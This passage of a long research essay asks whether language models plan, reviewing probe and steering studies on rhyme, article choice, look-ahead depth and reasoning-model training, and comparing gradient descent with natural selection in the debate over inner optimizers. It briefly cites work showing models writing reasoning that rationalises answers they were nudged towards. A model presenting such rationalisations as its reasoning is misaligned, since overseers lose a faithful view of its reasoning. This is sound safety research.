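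In one respect this is stronger evidence than most of the chess experiments provide, because the researchers replaced the planned outcome with a different one instead of only disrupting it. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the Plan?* that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that outsiders cannot reproduce them. The evidence also doesn't establish that the model compared its options. Two candidate words were active, but the model may have settled on one without predicting what kind of line each would lead to.

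### Information about the future, and whether the model uses it

Researchers outside Anthropic have studied planning in open models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the next paragraph they could recover from a model's activations at a paragraph break. They count a model as planning at a given scale if they can decode information about text of that length before the model writes it.

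They studied a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. One of their methods copied the activations into a blank prompt and let the model continue from there. Another translated them into the code of a separate program that turns codes into text. They scored the similarity between the recovered paragraph and the real one:

| What the researchers used to guess the next paragraph | Average similarity |
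|---|---|
| A blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations translated into text | 0.55 |
| All of the preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations therefore contained about as much information as the next five tokens would. Outlines of whole documents were harder to recover, and only 24% of the recovered outlines shared even minimal details with the real ones. In a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, information about the next paragraph's topic was mostly absent until the paragraph break.

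Predicting a model's later output from its activations doesn't establish that the model plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model would have nothing to plan. The paper therefore sets two conditions. In *forward planning*, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to it. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" early, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would have written "is" in between anyway, so this would not be backward planning.

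*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) similarly distinguishes two kinds of evidence. A *planning-compatible representation* is information about upcoming text that a probe can read much better at one position than at others, and that could serve a plan. A *causally active planning site* is a position where replacing the activations with those from a different text redirects what the model goes on to write, which shows that the information there affects the output.

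### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the right article depends on a noun the model has not yet written. All five models chose "a" more than 80% of the time when it was correct. Only the largest did so for "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

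The largest model had features for the coming noun that were active before it wrote the article. When Hanna and Ameisen set these features to zero, the model became less likely to write "an" where "an" was correct. In sentences that models had got wrong, making the noun features five times stronger greatly increased the probability of "an", even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Strengthening random features did not help. The middle-sized models therefore seem to have had a working mechanism that they often activated too weakly.

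Hanna and Ameisen found that an "accountant" feature favours "an" mostly through intermediate steps, rather than through a direct association between two words that often occur together. Changing the noun features had much less effect when they kept the model's other features fixed. They answer the objection that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word by pointing out that models also choose between "is" and "are" based on a number they have not yet written. An example is "there is 1 dog left", which is hard to see as a single word. Smaller models could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

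This is planning in a very modest sense, since it reaches only a word or so ahead. But nobody trained the models to do it, and it appeared as the models got larger. Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in all 23 open models they tested, including some with only 1 billion parameters. When they steered a model towards a different noun as it finished reading a question, the model also changed the article it wrote before the noun.

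### Whether open models plan whole lines

The evidence on couplets is more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for one rhyming sound at the end of the first line and strengthened the features for another. The largest Qwen-3 model then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets. It normally rhymes successfully in about 60%. This result satisfies the condition for forward planning.

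To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of each line and had the model supply it again while they still steered it towards the new rhyme. The model reached that rhyme about as often from the original line as from the line it had written under steering, so the words in between had apparently done little to prepare for the new ending. The model's features suggest this was because it wrote most of the line with little influence from the rhyme, then near the end retrieved the sound it needed from the first line.

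Maar and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism". To steer a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they calculated

s = 1.5 × (average activations for "pain" lines − average activations for "sick" lines)

and added s to the activations at one token near the end of the first line. This usually worked about as often as the model rhymed normally. After a line ending in "wing", for instance, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

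They also looked for backward planning by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to complete the second line. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, even though nothing indicated that a rhyme was required. The lines therefore led towards their endings, at least to some extent.

How strongly steering results show planning depends largely on where the researchers intervene. In most of the models Maar and colleagues tested, steering had a strong effect only at the last word of the first line, the word the next line must rhyme with. Changing the activations there is not very different from changing the word itself, so a model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the second line, by looking back for the sound, would also switch. Steering at the newline, where Anthropic had found the plan in Claude, had a pronounced effect only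 in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Ma and Rui tested both positions in 14 models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the newline, and in every family the signal was stronger in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at each position with those from a couplet that called for a different rhyme. When they did this in all layers at once, the models switched to the new rhyme this often:

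| Model | Changed at the last word of the first line | Changed at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Information at the newline had a substantial causal effect only in the largest Gemma model. In the other models, it was readable but had almost no effect. When Ma and Rui changed one layer at a time in the largest Gemma model, changes at the rhyme word worked in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30. Changes at the newline then began to work, reaching 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads carried nearly all of this information from the rhyme word to the newline. The tests used only five pairs of prompts, so the 95% interval for the 63% figure is wide, from 48% to 78%, but the difference from the other models is too large to be due to sampling error.

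A model may still prepare for a rhyme even if no planning site is found at the newline. It could attend to the rhyme word each time it writes a token and adjust its choice, without storing a plan in one place. The results are easiest to reconcile if most open models of this size prepare for a rhyme over the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen found hints of such local planning in the larger models they studied, for phrases such as "in the night". Planning a whole line in advance may require a larger model, or a kind of training that Gemma and Claude received and the others did not.

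### How many steps fit into one pass

Rhyming shows that a model is aiming for a later word, but not how many steps ahead it can work through. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures the number of steps with a puzzle in which several branches of equal length spread out from a starting point. The model sees a list of the connections, the starting point and the far end of one branch. It must name the first point on the way there without writing anything down first. The branches look alike near the start, so a model can beat guessing only by tracing connections along the branch.

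Xu and colleagues trained each model on branches of a single length and gave it only the right answers. They counted a length as solved if the model did reliably better than chance with at least one number of branches.

| Model | Longest branch solved |
|---|---|
| Small transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen3 32B, after further training | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o, after further training | 5 steps |
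| GPT-5.4, given a few solved examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

The large models did much better with many branches, but hardly better with long ones. GPT-5.4's result is a lower limit, because outsiders cannot train that model further, and later models may do better.

Training first taught each model to name some neighbour of the starting point, which is no better than guessing among the branches. After that, the model either discovered the whole method or made no further progress. Tracing only two steps of a five-step branch doesn't improve the answer, so gradient descent has no partial success to build on. This is the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues raised.

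The network itself could represent longer searches. No model learned anything from training on six-step branches, but the best models trained on shorter branches did better than chance on branches of up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite Saparov and colleagues (2025), who mixed easy and hard problems in training and got small transformers to look ahead at least 15 steps. When training includes easy problems, each additional step of lookahead improves results, as it probably did in Sokoban.

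The small transformer seems to have traced the branch backwards from the target to the start. This finds the path without comparing alternatives, so it is not quite runtime planning. But a planner would also need to follow consequences through several steps, and these models could follow only a few.

Designers can train for look-ahead directly. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had a transformer feed its activations back into itself several times before it wrote certain tokens, and trained each repetition to predict a token further ahead. The share of full-sized Sudokus it solved rose from 12.5% to 35.5%. An ordinary model given the same number of extra tokens, but not trained to look ahead with them, still solved 12.5%. Because the designers trained for look-ahead deliberately, the result isn't evidence that it arises without such training. It does suggest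 that ordinary training can leave a useful kind of look-ahead undeveloped.

One reason, which Hanna and Ameisen mention, is that in pretraining the model always predicts the next token of a text that somebody else has written. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it loses a little accuracy on that token, but it then receives the correct "an" and can easily predict "accountant", so bad preparation reduces its overall accuracy very little. A model that trains on its own writing has to continue from its own mistakes, which they suggest may put more pressure on it to plan.

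### Planning in written reasoning

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, but a model can get around this limit on depth by writing down an intermediate result and continuing from it in the next pass. Millidge had this loop in mind when he allowed that an optimizer might form across many passes. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backwards from the target, the models solved branches of 20 steps after only 20 parameter updates, although the researchers had taught them every step.

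*Reasoning models* are closer to the case of interest because much of their training rewards the answer and not the steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, a well-known example released in 2025, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model's written reasoning became longer as training went on.

One common method for this is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program gives each a reward r of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each solution then gets a score

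A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes tokens in solutions with positive scores more likely and tokens in solutions with negative scores less likely. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

The score applies to a whole solution. Suppose a model factors an equation incorrectly, substitutes the result back in, gets two sides that don't match, and then solves the equation with a different method. The reward makes all of this more likely, including the failed attempt and the check that exposed it. If solutions with such checks are right more often, checking will become more common, even without an instruction to check. Longer reasoning also becomes more common if it leads to more right answers.

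When a model reasons in writing, it can write down an option, work out where it leads, and drop it for another. This is closer to runtime planning than anything researchers have found in the activations, but whether the model is really planning depends on whether the written steps determine its answer.

### Whether training creates the ability or draws it out

Researchers disagree about how much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning. Some think that training on checkable answers creates new ways of reasoning, while others think that pretraining has already supplied them and reinforcement learning only makes the model use them more often.

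A model that solves a problem far more often after training might fit either view. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts before reinforcement learning and 80% afterwards. Judged on a single attempt, it seems to have gained a new ability. But with 100 attempts, the original model would have had an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once. A fair comparison should therefore also test the original model over many attempts.

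GRPO works only if the model can already solve a problem occasionally, because when every solution in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and training has nothing to reinforce. At a success rate of 2%, a group of eight contains a correct solution about 15% of the time, which is enough for training to begin. At a success rate of one in a million, a group would almost never contain one.

Yet drawing out small abilities can produce a large one. If a model gets each step of a solution right half the time, it completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. If training on short problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, it completes the 20-step solution in 36% of attempts. Training reinforced only what the model had already done, but the final model regularly does what the original practically never could. Whether training created this ability therefore depends largely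 on how "created" is defined.

Results from the branch puzzle support both sides, though they concern unwritten reasoning and ordinary training on right answers. The small transformer had no pretraining, so training on the puzzle must have created its three-step method. The large models, however, planned to nearly the same depth with a few solved examples in the prompt as they did after further training, though less reliably. Training on answers alone did little to extend what these models could already do after pretraining.

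In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B, a model without a built-in reasoning mode, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. On three puzzles that require many steps, it outperformed newer Qwen3 models that had such a mode, usually while writing about a tenth as much. Reinforcement learning on specific tasks can therefore produce effective written procedures without making them very long. But the model had already learned to explain its work step by step from pretraining and instruction tuning, so its improvement fits both views.

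### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model might settle on its answer first and then write reasoning that leads to it. Maar and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote explanations justifying those answers. Later research found the same in newer reasoning models.

Xu, Yu and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in its written reasoning, on 12 kinds of task. In the *Parity* task, the model has to decide whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. The probe did no better than chance while the model was counting, and its accuracy exceeded 90% only after the last count. In another task, the model had to decide whether two points lie on the same ring of connections, and the probe could predict the answer only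 once the model had written out a complete path or ring.

A probe can miss information that is present, so its failure alone would not prove that the models had yet to work out the answer. But the models were also close to chance on these two tasks when they had to answer without writing anything. Together, these results make it very likely that the models used the written steps to reach the answer. A more direct test would be to change one of the written counts and see whether the answer changes too.

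On easier questions, however, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens, which Xu, Yu and colleagues attribute to a rough impression based on familiar patterns. They also built a system that uses these signals to determine when a model can skip its written reasoning. Qwen3 32B could skip it on up to 16.2% of problems with almost no loss of accuracy. So written reasoning matters most when the model can't reach the answer in a single pass. *The Depth Ceiling* cites Emmons and colleagues (2025), who similarly concluded that written reasoning tends to reflect the model's actual process when the task can't be done without it.

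Even when a model relies on its written reasoning to reach an answer, it does not seem to plan that reasoning in advance. Xu, Yu and colleagues describe the model's planning horizon as short, with each step preparing mainly for the next. They also found that a few uncertain positions in the text were a better predictor of whether the answer would be right than an average over the whole text. Much written reasoning seems to consist of routine steps, with an occasional choice that decides whether the attempt succeeds.

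This is compatible with planning, since a person working out a route on paper may not know where the calculation will lead. The comparison takes place in the written reasoning, while the network produces each step and determines whether to keep or drop a line of thought.

### What human text supplies

Natural selection produced the first planners without any existing examples of planning. Language models learn from text written by people, many of whom were planning. A language model that plans is therefore not an independent repeat of what natural selection did.

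A finished couplet contains the words that lead up to the rhyme, but no record of the poet choosing the rhyme first. A network predicts such lines better if it anticipates the last word, so training on them favors planning. Gradient descent still had to produce the planning mechanism in Claude and Gemma without examples of the process to learn from.

A worked solution shows planning when the writer says that an approach has failed and tries another. The model can learn to imitate the procedure as well as its results, much as a child can learn from an adult who thinks aloud. Written reasoning is therefore more likely than rhyming to get its form from human planners. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the imitated habits that produce right answers, and it may combine them in ways that no writer did.

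The small transformer in the branch puzzle learned to look three steps ahead without any human text. GPT-4o, which is vastly larger and was pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing, looks only two steps further. So gradient descent can produce shallow look-ahead without human examples, and adding them does not readily give a network deep look-ahead within a single pass. Human examples appear to help much more with reasoning that the model can write down.

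Because language models learn from text written by people who plan, they cannot show how often an outer optimizer would produce written, deliberate planning without planners to learn from. This affects the comparison with natural selection more than it affects predictions about future models, because developers will probably keep training models on human text, and models that learn planning from people still plan.

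### Long tasks and what they reveal

Models also carry out tasks that involve hundreds of actions, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. Kwa and colleagues (2025) measured the length of such tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes about half the time. Pochinkov and colleagues take the growth of these horizons as a sign that models think ahead to some extent.

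However, a long task does not require an equally long plan. Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey could reach safety much farther away than it could look ahead, because it replanned after every move. A model repairing a program can likewise make a change, run the tests, read the error message and make another change. It may need to look only a step or two ahead each time, using the test results to correct its mistakes. The time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how far ahead the model looks.

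Success on long tasks also depends on the program around the model. Engineers may write this program to ask the model for a list of subtasks, store the list and remind the model of the next item. If the model then follows the list for hours, part of its persistence comes from the engineers' program. Researchers could measure this part by running the same model on the same tasks without the list or reminders.

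Tasks with delayed consequences would be more informative. An agent might have to choose at the start between two designs, one of which fails only at the end, without earlier warning. If the agent chose well in many unfamiliar versions of the task, and changed its choice when the researchers changed the later consequences, trial and error could not explain its success. Its written reasoning might then contain the comparison between the designs. If it chose equally well without writing anything, researchers would have to look for the plan in its activations, where experiments with open models have so far found only short plans.

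## Where natural selection and gradient descent differ

The argument from precedent depends on a resemblance between gradient descent and natural selection. In theory, nearly the same equation describes both processes, but natural selection changes genomes, while gradient descent changes the network itself. They also differ in the feedback they use, in how long the finished system can compute, and in whether anyone wants the result to be a planner.

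### A shared equation

The biologist Russell Lande gave the standard equation for how selection changes a population's average traits in one generation:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here z̄ is the list of average trait values. The *selection gradient*, β, lists how steeply reproductive success rises with each trait when the others stay the same. G is a table of *genetic covariances*, which records how much heritable variation each trait has and which traits offspring tend to inherit together. A step of gradient descent is

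Δθ = −η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of parameters, L is the error, ∇L lists how steeply the error rises with each parameter, and η is a small positive number that scales the step. In both equations, the change is a slope multiplied by a factor that determines how far the system moves.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives this form from the definition of an average. Suppose half the birds in a population have 10-millimetre beaks and leave 0.8 times the average number of offspring, while the other half have 12-millimetre beaks and leave 1.2 times the average. If offspring have their parents' beaks, the average beak length rises from 11 to 11.2 millimetres. Relative reproductive success rises by 0.2 for each millimetre of beak, and multiplying this slope by the variance in beak length, which is 1, gives the 0.2-millimetre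 change in the average. As the variation in a population shrinks, slopes calculated across the population approach the slopes at a single point, which gradient descent uses.

Lande's G makes the two processes take different steps on the same slope. Suppose selection favours longer beaks with a slope of 0.2 and has no direct effect on body weight. If the genetic variance of beak length is 0.5 and its covariance with weight is 0.3, beak length rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Weight also rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 because the same genes affect both traits. Plain gradient descent with η = 0.5 would raise the number for beak length by 0.1 and leave the one for weight unchanged. Frank points out that the covariances in biology arise naturally, whereas the designers of a training method choose their equivalent. For example, Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, adjusts the step size separately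 for each parameter.

### When mutation and selection amount to a gradient step

Lande's equation starts from a population that already varies. The AI researcher Oly Sourbut started from mutation instead and worked out conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent are equivalent, as *Genes did misalignment first* notes.

In his simplest model, a parent produces one perfect copy of itself and one mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent. The genome is a list of numbers, and a mutation m adds a small random amount to each. If F is fitness, a small mutation changes it by about m · ∇F, so the mutant's chance of winning is slightly above one half if the mutation points uphill and slightly below if it points downhill. The average change per contest is then

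average of m × (½ + c m · ∇F) = cσ²∇F

Here c measures the strength of selection and σ² is the variance of the mutation in each number. The ½ drops out because mutations in opposite directions cancel. Sideways movements also cancel, because every mutation that leans one way has an equally likely mirror image with the same effect on fitness. The average step is therefore a gradient step, straight up the slope, although any single step may go in almost any direction.

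Sourbut says that real natural selection does not fully meet any of his conditions:

| Assumption | Real natural selection |
|---|---|
| Fitness depends on the genome in a fixed way | Fitness also depends on place, time and what other organisms do |
| The genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers | Genomes are sequences of discrete letters and can change length |
| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | Some mutations are more common than others |
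| Mutations are infinitely small | Most are small compared with the genome, but not infinitely so |
| One parent has two offspring, and genes never mix | Populations are large, and many species reproduce sexually |

He can replace the last assumption with a population of any size, as long as genes eventually mix throughout it. That version still excludes one species splitting into two, and neither version includes learning during an organism's lifetime.

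One critic objected that the match with ordinary training is looser than "equivalent" suggests. In *stochastic gradient descent*, the usual form of the method, each step uses a small sample of the training data, so its randomness reflects patterns in the data, such as two parameters that the examples always push in the same direction. In Sourbut's model the randomness comes from mutations, which have no such patterns. The size of the steps also depends on the slope differently. The critic would say only that both processes optimize locally and involve randomness. Sourbut considers this too weak, because the steps in his model point uphill on average. He regards the differences in step size and noise as minor, since practical training methods vary in them too.

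### What the equation leaves out

Even if natural selection and gradient descent were exactly equivalent, that would reveal little about what either process finds. Frank's general law also covers Bayesian updating, Newton's method for optimization and many other procedures, and he describes it as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. Fitting a straight line to data by gradient descent uses the same equation as training a language model, but the line has only two parameters, a slope and an intercept, and no values of them would make it able to plan.

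The equation describes a single step from the system's current state. The result of many steps depends on what the numbers control, where they start and how performance changes as they vary. After a thousand steps, natural selection on genomes and gradient descent on network parameters can therefore produce very different things, even though the same equation describes each step.

Researchers also disagree about whether gradient descent counts as selection. The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes selective processes, which keep what has worked, from predictive ones, which choose by forecasting results, and classes gradient descent as selective. A reader objected that gradient descent has no population, competition or culling, and cited *Evolutionary Strategies At Scale*, which found that an evolutionary method and gradient descent produced different behaviour in a language model. Sourbut replied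 that gradient descent can be seen as a contest among all possible small steps, and that both processes work locally with little or no foresight.

Natural selection and gradient descent both lack foresight, which supports the claim that training can produce planners but not any claim about how often it does. A commenter on *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* took a similar view, listing several parallels between evolution and training but counting inner optimizers among the more tenuous ones.

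### The genomic bottleneck

Natural selection affects the connections in a brain only indirectly, by changing the genome that guides the brain's growth. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculated how little of the wiring a human genome could specify directly.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome holds less than 1 gigabyte. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections in all. Naming the target of one connection means picking one neuron out of 10^11, which takes

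log₂(10^11) ≈ 37 bits

A full list of connections would therefore need about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times the genome's total capacity. Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck*. The wiring of a small enough brain fits within this limit. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which take only about 58,000 bits to list by the same method, and its wiring is nearly the same from one individual to the next.

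A large brain built from a genome must grow by general rules, such as repeating a pattern of local circuits. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial networks to study how a comparatively simple genome can produce trillions of connections that support complex behaviour at birth.

Gradient descent faces no such limit, because it sets every parameter directly. The largest Qwen-3 model in Hanna and Ameisen's experiments has 14 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 28 gigabytes, many times the size of the human genome, and none of that space has to describe how to grow a body. The model therefore has far more room for particular responses than a genome does. It still cannot store all of its training text, so it too has to find general patterns. If that text ran to 10 trillion tokens, the model would have one parameter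 for about every 700 tokens.

Hubinger and colleagues argued that a planner is a compressed policy. If so, the genomic bottleneck favoured planners in natural selection, and gradient descent has no equivalent pressure. In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov uses this difference to set aside the human example. He adds that future training methods might have a bottleneck of their own, for instance if developers spread training over many computers with slow connections between them. One reader replied that Vendrov overestimated the bottleneck's importance, because search is useful to humans whatever the size of their genome.

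Two facts in Zador's paper also weaken the case that the bottleneck led to planning. First, a small genome can encode many fixed responses. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Second, genomes could have been larger. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, so natural selection was not working under a fixed size limit, although a bigger genome may have disadvantages.

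The genomic bottleneck also favours learning more directly than planning. A genome that cannot list the right connections can specify a rule for adjusting them through experience, and an animal can learn this way without ever comparing predicted outcomes. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, so it is somewhat less likely to produce planners, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Feedback during a life and during training

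Natural selection depends on one result from each organism's life, the number of descendants it leaves. If a mother makes a good decision about water and a bad one about shelter, both affect that number, and their separate effects show up only across many other organisms with different genes.

Gradient descent gets much more information from each trial than natural selection does. *Backpropagation* works backwards through the network to calculate a slope for each parameter, which is how much a tiny change to that parameter would alter the error. For a network with 14 billion parameters, every training step yields 14 billion slopes.

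Mutation finds the uphill direction by trial and error. In a space with n dimensions, a random step typically gains only about 1/√n as much as a step of the same length straight up the slope. With 14 billion parameters, that fraction is less than 1/100,000. Natural selection still works partly because it has run for hundreds of millions of years on, by Zador's estimate, quadrillions of individuals, and partly because it changes growth rules that each affect many connections.

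Whether training favours planning or fixed responses depends more on when feedback arrives than on how much there is. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, a larger tuning budget barely changes which is favoured, though it raises the limit on how good a planner training can produce. In pretraining, a language model gets a correction for every token, so it can do well by making good separate predictions. Natural selection depends on results over an entire life, so it can favour a squirrel that stores food in autumn even though the squirrel gains nothing from it until winter. A process that selects for distant results can reward foresight, but it rewards an instinct for burying nuts just as readily.

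Training that rewards only a final answer, as much reasoning-model training does, is closer to natural selection in the timing of its feedback. Backpropagation still uses that reward to compute a gradient for each parameter.

Detailed slopes may also help gradient descent assemble a planner from parts that are useless alone. Suppose a planner needs one part that predicts outcomes, with strength a, and another that uses predictions to choose, with strength b, and that they improve performance by

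a × b

The slope with respect to a is b, and the slope with respect to b is a. If both parts are absent, both slopes are zero and gradient descent doesn't move. If each part has a strength of 0.1, each slope is 0.1 and the two parts grow together. Developers start training from random parameters, so traces of both parts may already exist. Real parts consist of many parameters that have to fit together, so the example shows only that mutual dependence doesn't necessarily stop training.

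A reader of *Optimisation* went further and suggested that gradient descent mostly strengthens useful circuits that already exist by chance in the random starting network. Another reader disputed the claim that most parameters end up at zero, which was part of the evidence for this suggestion. If the suggestion were right, gradient descent would produce a planner more easily in a larger network, because a larger network starts with more useful circuits.

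The difference in feedback therefore makes planning more likely to develop in some ways and less likely in others. Corrections after each output make planning less necessary, rewards for final results make it more useful, and precise gradients help with some of the obstacles to developing it.

### Computation at run time

A brain can keep working on a problem for as long as the animal has time, because activity passes from one set of neurons to others and back again. If a neuron takes about ten milliseconds to respond to another, a brain can perform about 100 sequential steps in a second and 6,000 in a minute. The animal can hold one possible outcome in mind while it works out the next.

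A transformer with 60 layers performs 60 stages of computation for each token, whether the token completes a common phrase or answers a hard question. The large models tested on Xu, Jettkant and Ruis's puzzle could trace only a few connections within their fixed number of stages.

Written reasoning raises this limit. If the model writes 1,000 tokens before it answers, information can pass through up to 60,000 stages, so the model can work for longer on a harder problem, as a person does.

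But only the chosen token goes from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it carries at most about 17 bits. Later passes can also read the activations of earlier ones, but each layer can read only what earlier passes had computed by the same depth. This adds memory without increasing the number of steps the model can compute in sequence. A brain has no comparable restriction on what it can carry from one moment to the next. A model that plans in writing has to put its intermediate results into words or symbols and recompute anything it leaves out.

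The fixed number of layers makes planners less likely within a single pass, but this limit comes from the architecture rather than from gradient descent. The Sokoban network was also trained by gradient descent, and it kept its state from move to move and improved its plans over time. The limit mostly disappears for language models that reason in writing.

Vendrov also qualifies his argument that fixed computing budgets count against search. He thinks gradient descent might still produce systems that *control* an outcome by comparing the present state with a desired one and acting to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this for temperature, and a learned system could do it at several levels at once. Such a system could pursue goals persistently and represent the outcomes it is steering towards without ever predicting the results of several options. Goal-directed behaviour in a trained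 network would then be weak evidence of planning.

### Pope's two-level objection

All these comparisons assume that training corresponds to natural selection, which Pope (2023) disputes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothesis that AI abilities will suddenly grow and become more general while methods for controlling AI stop working. Pope's account of how evolution works applies equally to planning.

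In most animals, he says, a generation is born, learns throughout its life and dies, and what it learned dies with it. Differences in reproduction then slightly change the species' genes. This gives two nested processes, and the inner one does far more updating. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* assumes, conservatively, that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

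2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates per generation

Natural selection updates the genes once per generation. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation through culture, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

Developers train an AI system in one long process that shapes the policy itself. To copy evolution, they would have to start millions of learners from scratch, let each one learn for a lifetime, and delete them all before making one small adjustment to the design. Pope concludes that training resembles what happens to a person's brain during life, and that evolution's closest counterpart is the search for better architectures and training settings, which uses much less computation than training.

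He cites research on nested training in support. A method called Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop. Natural selection had to rely on inner learners because it could change genes only once per generation. Gradient descent can put a useful response directly into the network, which reduces the pressure to produce a system that works out responses later.

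The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Pope demands too close a match. Almost any two cases differ in their causes, he argued, and if that made one irrelevant to the other, most reasoning from similar cases would fail. Pope answered that an observation supports a general tendency only if it would be less likely without one. If the two-level structure of evolution was enough by itself to produce the human outcome, then that outcome was equally likely with or without a general tendency, and so is not evidence for one.

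Mowshowitz agreed that causal models matter more than counting similarities, but he and Pope still disagreed about which model is right. Pope's reasoning is strong against using human evolution to estimate how often training produces planners, but weaker against Hubinger and colleagues' explanation of why planners are useful, because evolution, lifetime learning and gradient descent can all favor planning when situations vary.

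In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit objects that death does not erase everything an animal has learned, because parents influence their young through imitation and teaching, chemical signals, conditions before birth and changes to the surroundings, such as a beaver's dam. He points to mirror neurons, which could provide a broad channel for copying a parent's behaviour. These neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do so, and they make up about 10% of neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex. A commenter replies that, without symbolic language, none of these channels can pass on much general knowledge about the world.

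Kulveit's examples show that the separation between generations is incomplete, but evolution is still a slow process that builds brains, and lifetime learning is still a fast process inside them. He still finds it reasonable to compare genetic evolution to a training process and brains to the mesa-optimizers it produces. He rejects the confidence with which people draw conclusions about AI from the rise of human culture, whose causes he considers poorly understood.

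### Which human process training resembles

The answer to Pope depends partly on how much of what the brain does is learned within a lifetime rather than set by evolution. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked LessWrong readers about the comparison. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that evolution is mostly a search for a learning algorithm, which varies the brain's architecture and what counts as a reward. He noted that other researchers, including the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, give lifetime learning a smaller role.

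Zador compares the training of a neural network to both evolution and learning. Much of what animals can do comes from their genes, so a network that starts from random parameters has to acquire both what an animal inherits and what it learns. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would describe this training about as accurately as "supervised learning".

Sourbut proposes another analogy, in which training corresponds to evolution and a model's adaptation to its input corresponds to lifetime learning. The meta-reinforcement learning networks of Wang and colleagues fit this well, since they kept learning after their parameters were frozen. Language models also adapt to examples in their input. But a model that reads a training text of 8,000 tokens has at most 8,000 chances to adapt before its parameters can change, while Pope estimates that a human brain makes 150,000 times as many updates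 between one genetic change and the next. Because gradient descent changes the parameters so often, much less depends on what the model learns between changes.

Evolution is the better comparison for an optimizer that can shape a mind only through a short description, such as a genome, while lifetime learning is better for a process that adjusts a mind directly and often. Current training is mostly of the second kind. That makes planners somewhat less likely than the evolutionary comparison alone would suggest, and it is a reason to look at how people come to plan during their lives.

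### Training data made by planners

Natural selection had no earlier planners to copy, whereas language models learn from people, who already plan. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues anticipated that a system trained to predict what people will do may have to reason about how they choose between options, and that it could then use the same machinery to make its own choices. The network might even need something similar to human judgment to predict human behaviour.

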